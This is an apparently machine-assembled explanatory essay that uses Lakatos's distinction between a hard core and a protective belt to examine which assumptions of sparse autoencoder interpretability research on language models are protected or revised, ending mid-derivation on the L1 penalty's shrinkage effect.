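# Core and revisable commitments of sparse autoencoder interpretability

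## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what are a hard core and a protective belt?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. This activity consists of long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. The autoencoder rewrites each list as a combination of a few active units, and researchers hope that each unit stands for one recognisable thing, such as text in Arabic script or references to court cases. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how a network arrives at its outputs by studying its internal parts. It became prominent in 2023, and the literature has grown quickly since. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies from language processing alone and asked, among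 other questions, why those studies disagree about whether the method is useful.

When a method like this gives disappointing results, researchers have to decide what went wrong. Networks may not organise their activity as the method requires, or they may do so but the researchers trained with a poor penalty or too few units. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) developed a vocabulary for such decisions, using examples mostly from physics and astronomy. No published analysis seems to apply it to sparse autoencoders, so any sorting of the field's claims into his categories is a reconstruction and has to be supported by what researchers assume in their papers and what they change.

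### Duhem's problem and Lakatos's answer

A scientific theory seldom predicts anything by itself. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation do not imply what anyone will see in the sky tonight. An astronomer has to add the positions, masses and velocities of the bodies concerned, along with some assumptions about the telescope. Write H for the theory, A for all these auxiliary hypotheses and O for the observation they jointly predict. A failed prediction then gives the following argument:

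1. If H and A are both true, then O.
2. O does not occur.
3. So H and A are not both true.

We can't tell from logic alone whether the fault lies in H or in any of the many assumptions in A, because the failed prediction is the same in each case. This is Duhem's problem, named after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. His book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* is the traditional reference for it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*.

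Karl Popper thought that scientists should say in advance which observations would refute a theory, and should not rescue it with ad hoc additions if those observations are made. Lakatos objected that good scientists often do otherwise, and are right to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives the example of stellar parallax. If the earth goes round the sun, nearer stars should appear to shift slightly against more distant ones over a year. For nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory in 1543, nobody could detect this shift. Astronomers kept the theory anyway, and in 1838 they detected the shift with better instruments. The mistake had been to assume that earlier telescopes were good enough to show it.

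In his 1970 essay "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes", Lakatos took as his unit of analysis the research programme, a sequence of theories that share some central claims. These claims are the programme's **hard core**, which its members decide not to give up when a prediction fails. That decision protects the core claims, which need not be better supported than anything else the members believe. The members instead change the **protective belt**, the auxiliary assumptions around the core.

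Two sets of rules go with this division. Under the **negative heuristic**, researchers do not aim refutations at the core. The **positive heuristic** is a partly worked-out set of suggestions for modifying the belt, which gives researchers some idea what to try when they meet an anomaly.

The discovery of Neptune is the standard example. By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed measurably from the path astronomers had computed using Newton's laws and a list of the bodies that pull on the planet. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept the laws but added an unseen planet to the list, and each calculated where it would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin pointed a telescope close to the position Le Verrier had sent him and found Neptune. Newton's laws were the hard core, and the assumption that no further planet existed was part of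 the protective belt. The positive heuristic was the general advice to look for another mass nearby when a planet strays from its computed path.

The same advice later failed. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun moves forward slightly faster than Newton's laws predict from the known bodies, and astronomers found no hidden body that explained the difference. They tolerated the discrepancy for decades, until Einstein's theory of gravitation explained it and replaced Newton's. Lakatos thought they had been right to wait, even though the core they were protecting was false. An astronomer in 1850 could not tell from a discrepancy alone whether it came from an unseen body or a false core, so scientists' refusal to give up a programme's core is no evidence that the core is true.

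Lakatos distinguished reasonable persistence from stubbornness by what a programme's repairs predict. A programme is *progressive* if each new version predicts something that neither its predecessors nor its rivals predict, and if some of these predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if its new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep turning out false. Positing Neptune was a clearly progressive repair, because it predicted a planet in a patch of sky where nobody had expected one. The distinction is always a matter of degree, and a degenerating programme can recover. It is less clear whether Lakatos thought scientists may abandon a degenerating programme before they have a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leans towards saying that he did, mainly because of his remarks about Marxism.

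### Neurons, activation vectors and the residual stream

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the *activation vector*. The *residual stream* is the running activation vector that every layer reads from and adds to, so it carries the results of earlier layers forward to later ones. A typical layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP ("multilayer perceptron") part, which processes each token separately. The hidden units of the MLP are its *neurons*. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple function. In small research models this function is often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative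 ones into zero.

An obvious way to understand such a network is to ask what makes each neuron respond. This works for some neurons, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A well-known neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units *polysemantic*, and a unit that responds to one meaning *monosemantic*. The residual stream is even harder to interpret this way. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) points out that there is little reason to expect its individual coordinates to correspond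 to anything meaningful.

Both groups suspected that the cause was *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A *feature* here is a property that the network itself represents. If the groups were right, the units to interpret are directions in the space of activation vectors, each a mixture of many neurons. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained with labels to detect one concept in an activation vector, can find directions only for concepts that somebody has already thought of and collected examples of. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it can in principle find directions that nobody was looking for.

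### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The method starts from an assumption about the form of the data, which is that every activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions taken from a large fixed stock:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the $i$-th direction, and $z_i$ is how strongly that direction is present. For any one token, nearly all the $z_i$ are zero. Finding directions that make this true is called sparse dictionary learning, which neuroscientists were already using to study the visual cortex in the 1990s.

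At first sight it looks hopeless. With an activation vector of 512 numbers and 4,096 directions, there are 512 equations for 4,096 unknown strengths, and in general infinitely many solutions. Only the demand that almost all the strengths be zero narrows them down, and finding the sparsest solution exactly is still computationally intractable in general. A sparse autoencoder settles for an approximation. Its first half, the encoder, guesses all the strengths in a single step, and its second half, the decoder, adds the directions back together. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder is

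$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

and the decoder is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_d .$$

If $\mathbf{x}$ has $n$ entries and the autoencoder has $m$ units, then $W_e$ is an $m \times n$ matrix of learned weights and $W_d$ is an $n \times m$ one. The biases $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are learned offsets with $m$ and $n$ entries. The $m$ entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are the activations of the autoencoder's units, which are called *latents*. The ReLU makes every activation zero or positive, and a latent is active when its activation is above zero. Column $i$ of $W_d$ is the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ of latent $i$, and the columns together form the *dictionary*. The vector $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction, the autoencoder's approximation of $\mathbf{x}$.

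Training adjusts the weights and biases to make the following loss small, on average over millions or billions of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\,\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The second is the *L1 penalty*, which multiplies $\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$, the sum of all the latents' activations, by $\lambda$, a number the researcher picks to set how strongly that sum is penalized.

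Suppose the activation vector is $(3, 4)$ and the dictionary has three directions, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The vector equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, and it also equals 5 times the third, so both reconstructions have zero error. The L1 sum is 7 for the first reconstruction and 5 for the second, so the penalty makes training favour the second, which uses a single latent. The example also shows why the dictionary directions must have a fixed length of 1. If training could double the length of the third direction, its latent's activation would drop from 5 to 2.5 and the penalty would halve, but the reconstruction would be no sparser.

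Researchers usually report an autoencoder's sparsity as *L0*, the average number of latents active on a token. A larger $\lambda$ lowers L0 but worsens the reconstruction, so every trained autoencoder reflects a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy.

The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few latents and contains no term for meaning. Researchers have to check afterwards whether a latent, which is something the autoencoder has learned, corresponds to a feature of the network or to anything a person would recognise. Lamsiyah and colleagues insist on this separation in their survey, but much of the literature, including both of the studies below, blurs it by calling the latents "features". Lamsiyah and colleagues also write the loss more generally, with an unspecified penalty $\Omega(\mathbf{z})$ in place of the L1 sum above, and later researchers have used other penalties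 and trained far larger dictionaries.

### The two studies of 2023

The two studies that established the method for language models both build on a report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who had proposed sparse autoencoders as a way of taking features out of superposition. The two research groups behind these studies followed each other's progress and published within weeks of each other.

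Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of two small open language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, where the activation vectors have 512 and 1,024 entries respectively. Their autoencoder was slightly simpler than the one above because it used the same weights for encoding and decoding. They expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the direction that represents it. For the main comparison, they made the dictionary twice as large as the activation vector, or 1,024 latents for Pythia-70M. A training run took under an hour on one graphics processor.

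To rate interpretability at scale, Cunningham and colleagues used an automated procedure from researchers at OpenAI. GPT-4 reads five text fragments on which a latent is highly active and writes a short explanation of what the latent responds to. GPT-3.5 then receives only the explanation and predicts how active the latent will be on each token of ten more fragments, five on which the latent is highly active and five chosen at random. The latent's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. They applied the same test to single coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, and directions found by two older statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA), using 150 directions for each.

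In the early layers the latents scored far higher than any of the alternatives, but the lead shrank in later layers. By layer 4 ICA did about as well, and in the final layer there was hardly any improvement left. The paper gives two possible explanations. Autoencoders may work less well in later layers, or the rating procedure may be at fault, since late features could be more complex and easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 never saw. This is an example of Duhem's problem, because the scores can't show whether the problem lies in the autoencoders or in the rating procedure.

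The absolute scores were also modest. They ranged from −0.11 to 0.57 for the first five latents in one layer-1 dictionary. The latent for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while the explanation "actions performed by a subject or object" had no predictive value.

A second experiment tested whether the network's output depends on these directions. The model had to supply "Bob" at the end of a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to somebody. The researchers ran the model on a variant with another name in Bob's place, recorded the latents, and copied their values into the original run a few at a time until the predictions resembled those for the variant. At layer 11 of Pythia-410M, this required changing fewer latents than PCA directions. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not show this advantage, which is decent evidence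 that the penalty was responsible for it.

They reported several limitations. When they replaced the layer-2 activations of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40, so the reconstructions had evidently lost a good deal of what the model uses. On MLP layers, many latents died during training, meaning that they never activated on any text. When the researchers varied the sparsity penalty, the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy changed smoothly, with no kink to mark a natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations, but wanted many more experiments before concluding so.

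Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a much smaller model in far more detail, a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from those neurons. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and most of the analysis used one with 4,096. Unlike Cunningham and colleagues, they let the encoder and decoder weights differ, because they found that similar latents need encoder weights angled away from each other to avoid being confused. They also revived dead latents during training by redirecting them toward inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

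For the main rating, one author scored 412 samples from 162 latents and neurons by hand, without knowing which were latents and which were neurons. The scale went up to 14 and covered, among other things, how specific his explanation was and how well it fitted the examples. He drew the samples from the whole range of activity, because a polysemantic neuron can look monosemantic if one inspects only its strongest responses. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not even form a hypothesis. Anthropic's model Claude also did better with latents when it was the rater. Given an explanation, it could tell which tokens a latent makes more likely 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing. These results leave out 460 of the 4,096 latents, about one in nine, which the team had first set aside because they were dead or almost never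 active.

The individual cases are perhaps more persuasive than the averages. One latent responds to Arabic script. This script makes up 0.13% of the model's training text, but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent and 98% of those that activate it strongly. No single neuron behaves like it. When the researchers held the latent at a high value, the model began to write Arabic characters in the middle of a list of numbers. A second transformer, trained from a different random starting point, yielded a latent whose activity correlated with the first one's at 0.91. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a latent and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This suggests that the latents are not just accidents of one training run, although the two transformers had the same design and training data.

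Bricken and colleagues measured how much of the MLP layer the autoencoder explained by replacing the layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This recovered 79% of the predictive performance lost when the output is deleted, and the largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5%. They asked readers to treat these figures with caution. They expected a long tail of rare features, each adding very little, so the last few per cent could take an enormous number of latents. They also declined to say whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

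Bricken and colleagues made one observation that could have counted against the idea of features in superposition. Their smallest dictionary had a single latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary of 4,096 latents had three, and the next size up had many more. If the network has one base64 feature, an autoencoder that finds it should keep finding it at any larger size. Bricken and colleagues kept the idea of superposition and changed an assumption about how features are arranged. They conjectured that features come in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary merges each cluster into one latent that a larger dictionary splits up. On that view, a latent that makes no sense at first may be a narrow feature that nobody has examined closely enough. Two of the three base64 latents were easy to explain, one as a latent for letters and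 the other as a latent for digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings it responded to and found that they contained readable text.

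## Which commitments are non-negotiable, and how can one tell?

Historians can sort Newtonian astronomy into core and belt because astronomers left two centuries of decisions behind them. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders on language models for only a few years, and they never agreed on a list of claims they would refuse to give up. Anyone who wants such a list has to infer it, and three tests help with this:

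1. *The founding test.* Did the founding papers assume the claim without running an experiment that could have counted against it?
2. *The setback test.* When results were bad, did researchers leave the claim alone and change something else?
3. *The removal test.* Would the method lose its point if the claim turned out to be false?

None of these tests is reliable alone. The founding papers assumed many things that nobody was attached to. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that one direction both detects a feature and represents it, but Bricken and colleagues did without that assumption. Researchers may also leave a claim alone because they haven't thought to doubt it. Whether a method has lost its point depends on what people wanted it for. The setback test comes closest to Lakatos's definition of a hard core, but a claim that passes all three tests is a much better candidate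 for the core than one that passes only one.

Linear features, superposition and sparsity appear in nearly every description of the method. Researchers seldom state two other claims that may matter as much: that each network has one true list of features, and that an accurate reconstruction of its activations shows how the network computes. The table lists a verdict for each of the five.

| Claim | Founding test | Setback test | Removal test |
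|---|---|---|---|
| Networks represent features as directions, and activation vectors are sums of them | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Networks represent more features than they have dimensions | Passes in part | Passes | Passes in part |
| Training for few active latents yields latents with one meaning | Passes in part | Passes | Passes |
| Each network has one true list of features | Passes in part | Fails | Passes only if the aim is a complete catalogue |
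| A sparse reconstruction of the activations reveals the computation | Passes in part | Passes | Passes if the aim is to explain the network |

### Linear features, superposition and sparsity

Bricken and colleagues based their assumption that features are linear on earlier work. Researchers had found, for example, that in some word-vector models, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". Bricken and colleagues reasoned that if some directions are meaningful, there is probably a "basic set" of directions that combine to give the others. Elhage and colleagues (2022), whose paper *Toy Models of Superposition* prompted the search for methods like sparse autoencoders, had also accepted linearity based on earlier findings and theoretical arguments. Neither group ran an experiment that could have refuted it. A sparse autoencoder's decoder can only add directions together, so if a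 feature is not a direction, no single latent can represent it correctly.

Researchers also kept linearity when results were bad. When Cunningham and colleagues found that their latents had almost no advantage in late layers, they suspected the autoencoders or the rating procedure, not linearity. Bricken and colleagues cite a clearer case. Li and colleagues had studied a network trained on the board game Othello and found that the colour of the piece on a square did not seem to correspond to a direction. Nanda and colleagues then found a direction for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move. They kept linearity and changed the proposed feature, much as Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and changed the list of planets. As for the removal test, if features were not directions at all, the columns of the decoder matrix would correspond to nothing in the network.

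Superposition began more tentatively, and both founding papers call it a hypothesis about why neurons are polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues had demonstrated it in small artificial networks and thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". But Bricken and colleagues said they chose a dictionary larger than the layer it describes because they believed in superposition.

They also kept the superposition hypothesis after a setback. Before turning to autoencoders, they had tried to train language models without superposition by allowing very few neurons, sometimes only one, to be active at once. This removed superposition, but the neurons still responded to several unrelated things. They explain the result with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally likely inputs, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is always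 right about A but has to guess among three tokens for the other inputs, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two inputs. Polysemantic neurons are thus weak evidence for superposition, because they can occur without it. The group gave up on sparse architectures but continued to explain ordinary models by superposition.

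The removal test gives a mixed result for superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. If a network had no more features than dimensions, a small autoencoder could still look for directions that do not line up with neurons. But there would be no reason to train one with eight times as many latents as the layer has neurons, and older methods such as principal component analysis would be serious rivals again. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review, gives superposition as a key reason those methods fell out of favour, since they cannot find more directions than there are dimensions.

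The third commitment, sparsity as a route to single meanings, combines two claims. The first is that features are sparse, so only a few are present on any token. Bricken and colleagues took this from a long-standing hypothesis about natural data and admitted that they knew little about the features of language models. The second is that training for sparsity produces latents with one meaning. They tested this with blind ratings, which could have contradicted it. They did not test whether sparser descriptions are in general easier to interpret, which Sharkey and colleagues identify as an implicit assumption of the method. When later work suggested that too much pressure towards sparsity makes latents worse, most researchers changed the penalty but kept training for few active latents. They had little choice, because nothing else in the method singles out one reconstruction from the infinitely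 many possible ones.

### How the three depend on one another

A small example shows how these claims are connected. Suppose a network has two dimensions for three features, and gives them directions of length 1 that are 120° apart:

$$\mathbf{a}=(1,\,0),\qquad \mathbf{b}=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad \mathbf{c}=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

A feature is read off by multiplying the entries of the activation vector by the matching entries of the feature's direction, adding the products, and applying a ReLU. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the sums are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU turns the negative sums into zero, so all three readings are correct. If the first two features are both present, their readings are each ½, which is too low but still distinguishable from the third feature's reading. If all three are present, the activation vector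 is (0, 0), the same as if none were.

Superposition depends on sparsity, because features can be read accurately from activations only when few are present together. It also depends on linearity, because it assumes that activation vectors are sums of feature directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains the dependence on linearity. In a toy model, researchers can inspect the feature directions, which are parameters of the model. In a trained network, researchers need a hypothesis about how properties of the input relate to activations before they can apply a definition of superposition, and the linear representation hypothesis provides one.

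Linearity does not depend on the other two commitments, superposition and single meanings. A network could have linear features and plenty of room for all of them. It could also have linear features in superposition that no human would recognise, as Lewis Smith (2024) points out in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. His example is the counter in a program that repeats a step a fixed number of times. The counter has a simple and definite job, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, and only someone who understood the program would know what it was. So the claim about single meanings needs its own evidence, and it could fail without affecting linearity or superposition. A failure of linearity would be much worse, since the other two commitments are stated in terms of it.

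### Is there one true list of features?

Smith, an interpretability researcher, distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. In the weak version, networks represent some or many of their features as directions, while in the strong version they represent all or nearly all of them that way. The strong feature hypothesis adds to the strong version that a person can understand every direction in isolation, so that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network. Smith suspects that many researchers relied on this hypothesis without being prepared to defend it, much as economists use theories that assume people are always rational while knowing they are not.

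The founding papers only partly support his suspicion. Bricken and colleagues took no side on whether features are real, but they preferred a sparse autoencoder to stronger dictionary-learning algorithms partly because the stronger algorithms might recover features "which the model itself cannot access". This worry is hard to make sense of unless there is a fact about which features the model has.

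Smith gives several reasons for doubting that there is such a list:

- Simple concepts may not exist. It is unclear whether "dog" is one concept or a combination of breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complex than "dog".
- A larger dictionary can get further from the truth. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes using three directions for colour and three for shape. An autoencoder with enough latents may learn all nine combinations, such as "red circle", instead of the six directions the network uses.
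- A system can know something without representing it anywhere in particular. A chess program may prefer one move to another because of a search through thousands of positions. The preference is real, but there may be no variable inside the program that holds the reason for it. Smith takes this idea of *tacit* representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

The first of these arguments shows that human concepts have no natural smallest unit, but a network might still have a definite set of its own. The second is about what autoencoders find, and it even assumes that the network has six true directions. The argument about tacit representation is the most serious, because it would apply even to a perfect autoencoder. But it establishes only a possibility, and Smith himself would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in the weights of a language model.

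Researchers did not protect the idea of one true list of features the way they protected linearity, and they evidently could give it up and carry on. Cunningham and colleagues were ready to doubt it in 2023, when they varied the penalty and found no natural stopping point. In a later review of his own post, Smith wrote that the strong hypothesis had lost much of its following and that he should have called it wrong outright, but that people still found sparse autoencoders valuable for exploration. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, now treat it as established that the features an autoencoder finds are not a unique decomposition of the network's activity.

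Some interpretability plans require a true list of a network's features. Elhage and colleagues proposed to make AI systems safer by listing all of a network's features and checking whether any are dangerous. An incomplete list would not guarantee safety, because a dangerous feature might be missing. Even a complete list of directions would not guarantee it if the network also does important things by other means. Smith says it matters whether one is looking for examples or for exhaustive guarantees. The true list is a core commitment of this more ambitious project, but the wider programme does not need it.

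### From activations to computation

The loss that trains a sparse autoencoder doesn't depend on what the network later does with its activations. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a latent's effect on the output could then serve as an independent check. They tested the link between reconstruction and computation one latent at a time, but they had no test of whether the whole dictionary matches the steps the network takes from input to output.

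Sharkey and colleagues object that activations are not mechanisms. A network's weights and nonlinear functions do the computing, and activations are what they act on. A complete record of the activations would help someone who wants to understand the mechanisms, but that person would still have to work them out. Researchers have responded by changing which activations they predict. A *transcoder* takes in the activations before a layer and predicts those after it, and a *crosscoder* may reconstruct several layers at once. Both still assume that sparse structure in activations is a guide to the computation. If that were false, a dictionary might still sort text by topic well, but it would explain nothing about how the network works. The assumption therefore belongs in the core for anyone whose aim is mechanistic interpretability, even though few lists of the field's hypotheses include it.

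### How insiders describe the foundations

Sharkey and colleagues name three ideas behind sparse dictionary learning. The first two are that concepts map linearly onto activations and that models represent many more concepts than they have dimensions (superposition). The third describes what the method does, which is try to recover those concepts. The review lists the assumption that sparse units are interpretable separately, among the method's limitations. Smith also begins with linearity and superposition, and says that much of the work assumes, without acknowledging it, that each unit has a single meaning. Researchers in the field thus agree that linearity and superposition are core commitments, but are less sure where to place the assumption that sparse units are interpretable.

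Researchers are also less committed to these ideas than the word "core" might suggest. The review leaves open whether superposition is "fundamentally valid or merely pragmatically useful", although its authors include Joshua Batson, who helped write one of the founding papers, and Lee Sharkey, who helped write the other. This is compatible with Lakatos's account, because scientists can protect a claim from refutation in their daily work and still admit in a review that it may be false.

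Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, uses Thomas Kuhn's philosophy of science to tell the history of interpretability. For Kuhn, a paradigm is a shared set of theories, methods and standards within which researchers solve puzzles, until unsolved anomalies pile up, cause a crisis and eventually lead to a new paradigm. Sharkey thinks interpretability took most of its concepts from neuroscience and earlier work on neural networks, and has passed through two smaller paradigms, or "waves", of its own. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers studied individual neurons, and polysemantic neurons caused the crisis. The second began in 2022 with superposition, and sparse dictionary learning soon followed. By 2025 it had a long list of anomalies, starting with the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature, and Sharkey thought a second crisis had begun.

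Kuhn's scheme does not rank the parts of a paradigm by how firmly people hold them, but Sharkey's history is good material for the setback test. At the end of the first wave, researchers held that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and hoped to find them in neurons. When neurons turned out to be polysemantic, researchers stopped equating features with neurons but still treated features as fundamental. The approach that Sharkey now favours, *parameter decomposition*, drops that commitment too. It splits the network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, such that the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input. It treats mechanisms as the fundamental units, and a feature as just a property of the input that activates a mechanism. Parameter decomposition still requires sparsity but decomposes weights instead of activations, so it is better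 seen as a rival to the sparse autoencoder programme than as another version of it. Sharkey says its methods are not yet scalable or robust enough to show that they resolve the anomalies in practice.

### Does a tool need a core?

Many people who use sparse autoencoders would say that they hold none of these commitments. They look through the latents for ideas, test them by other means, and do not mind whether the dictionary describes anything accurately. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also turned towards practical aims. Such users need not have a hard core of commitments. The commitments apply to people who draw conclusions about the network from its latents, for example that a model represents deception because a latent for deception was active.

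Still, an autoencoder has assumptions built into it whatever its user believes. In the version with a ReLU, latent $i$ is active on an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ only if

$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+b_i>0,$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is row $i$ of the encoder matrix and $b_i$ is the latent's bias. The vectors that satisfy this condition all lie on one side of a flat boundary. Now imagine that the activation vectors for one concept form a small cluster, and that vectors for other concepts surround it in a ring. No flat boundary separates the cluster from the whole ring, so no single latent can pick out this concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, and also Hindupur and colleagues, argued in 2025 that every sparse autoencoder builds in assumptions about how concepts are arranged. With a different encoder the boundary may have another shape, so any particular assumption of this kind belongs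 to the protective belt. Researchers can exchange one for another, but they can't do without one altogether.

The decoder has its own built-in assumption that features combine only by addition. If a network had one direction each for "dog", "man" and "bites", their sum would be the same whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) calls this the "bag of features" model and asks whether networks have further structure, as most computer programs do. A user who is just looking for ideas may never notice such structure if it exists, because nothing in the dictionary will reveal it.

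Purely practical users also learn less from failure. If a latent does worse than a simple alternative, they can switch, but they have no reason to ask what the failure implies about the network. A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that judging interpretability by practical results alone harms the whole field. Interpretability methods carry an overhead that simpler baselines do not, so the work that survives will be whatever beat those baselines, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model. The warning is fair, but a programme that never has to beat a baseline can go on protecting its core for a very long time.

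### Can a core change?

The philosopher Larry Laudan argued, against Lakatos, that the claims scientists protect change over time. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he pointed out that absolute space and time were central for Newtonians in the eighteenth century but no longer so for many of their successors in the nineteenth. Lakatos had already conceded part of this, writing that a hard core takes shape slowly, by trial and error.

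Superposition began as an auxiliary hypothesis and later became a core commitment. According to Sharkey, Goh was perhaps the first to write about it, in 2016, and Olah and colleagues were probably the first to offer it as an explanation of polysemantic neurons, in 2018. At that point it let researchers keep the older claim that networks are made of features, despite evidence of neurons that responded to several things. By 2023 researchers were designing autoencoders around superposition and using it to explain other anomalies.

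Laudan's objection has more force against linearity. According to Sharkey and colleagues, earlier definitions of the linear representation hypothesis required each feature to be one-dimensional, meaning that it varies along a single line. Researchers have since found apparent exceptions, such as the months of the year, which form a circle in some models. Under the current definition, concepts combine by adding their vectors, and the intensity of a concept is the scale of its vector. This change could be described as clarifying the core or as quietly dropping part of it. If there is no way to decide which description is right, the idea of a hard core is empty, because researchers could replace every claim in the core and keep the names.

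### When is a weakened claim still the same commitment?

A workable rule is that a weakened claim is still the same commitment if it justifies the same step in the method as the original, and if some possible observation of the network would still count against it. Replacing the L1 penalty with another one easily satisfies this rule, because researchers who use the new penalty still choose the solution with few active latents, and for the same reason.

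The loss of one-dimensional features is more complicated, because the old claim justified two commitments. By the rule, the commitment to reconstructing an activation vector as a sum of directions has survived, but the commitment to treating each latent as one whole feature has not, since a circle needs at least two directions. It is disputed whether researchers had to give up the second commitment. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that circles can arise when a network compresses one-dimensional features whose occurrences are correlated, although it also reports features that encode coordinates along a direction and may be a real exception. It adds that the field has no agreed formulation of the hypothesis.

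A commitment can also change while its name stays the same. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims that researchers have often treated as equivalent. *Linear representation* means that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, which justifies changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction. *Linear accessibility* means that a linear probe can read the feature from the activation vector, which justifies using such a probe. In the example with three directions in two dimensions, when all three features are present, the vector is still their sum, so representation holds. But that sum is zero, so accessibility fails. A researcher who defends one claim with evidence for the other has changed commitments, even if both are called "linear".

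Retreating from the strong to the weak version of the linear hypothesis fails the rule for anyone who wanted a complete catalogue of features. If only some features are directions, a dictionary of directions will be incomplete however large it gets. The weak version still justifies searching for particular features, which is all many users want. But it is very hard to refute, because a handful of meaningful directions is enough to make it true, and researchers have already found those.

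In the discussion under his post, Smith says that if someone finds a mechanism that does not work through directions, defenders can save the hypothesis even more easily by adopting a vaguer definition of "feature". He calls this a common move. At the extreme, they would define a feature as whatever a sparse autoencoder finds. Every feature would then be a direction by definition, so no experiment on a network could show otherwise.

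## Which choices has the programme revised, and what did each revision leave untouched?

Within two years, researchers had questioned or replaced every setting of the 2023 autoencoders: the L1 penalty, the level of sparsity, the dictionary size, and the layer that activations were taken from. These changes are easy to find because researchers announce them in titles and abstracts. What they left unchanged is harder to find, and the best evidence is usually in the equations that one group copies from another without comment.

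### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

Researchers want to keep L0, the number of active latents, low. Training adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, but L0 gives no such direction because it changes only in whole units, and almost every small weight change leaves it the same. The L1 penalty instead uses the sum of the activations, which does respond to small changes. However, it also penalizes latents for being strongly active, which researchers had no reason to want.

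A single latent is enough to show the damage. Suppose the activation vector is $x$ times the latent's direction, and the direction has length 1. If the latent's activation is $z$, the loss is

$$(x-z)^2+\lambda z .$$

Its derivative with respect to $z$ is $-2(x-z)+\lambda$, which is zero when

$$z = x-\frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

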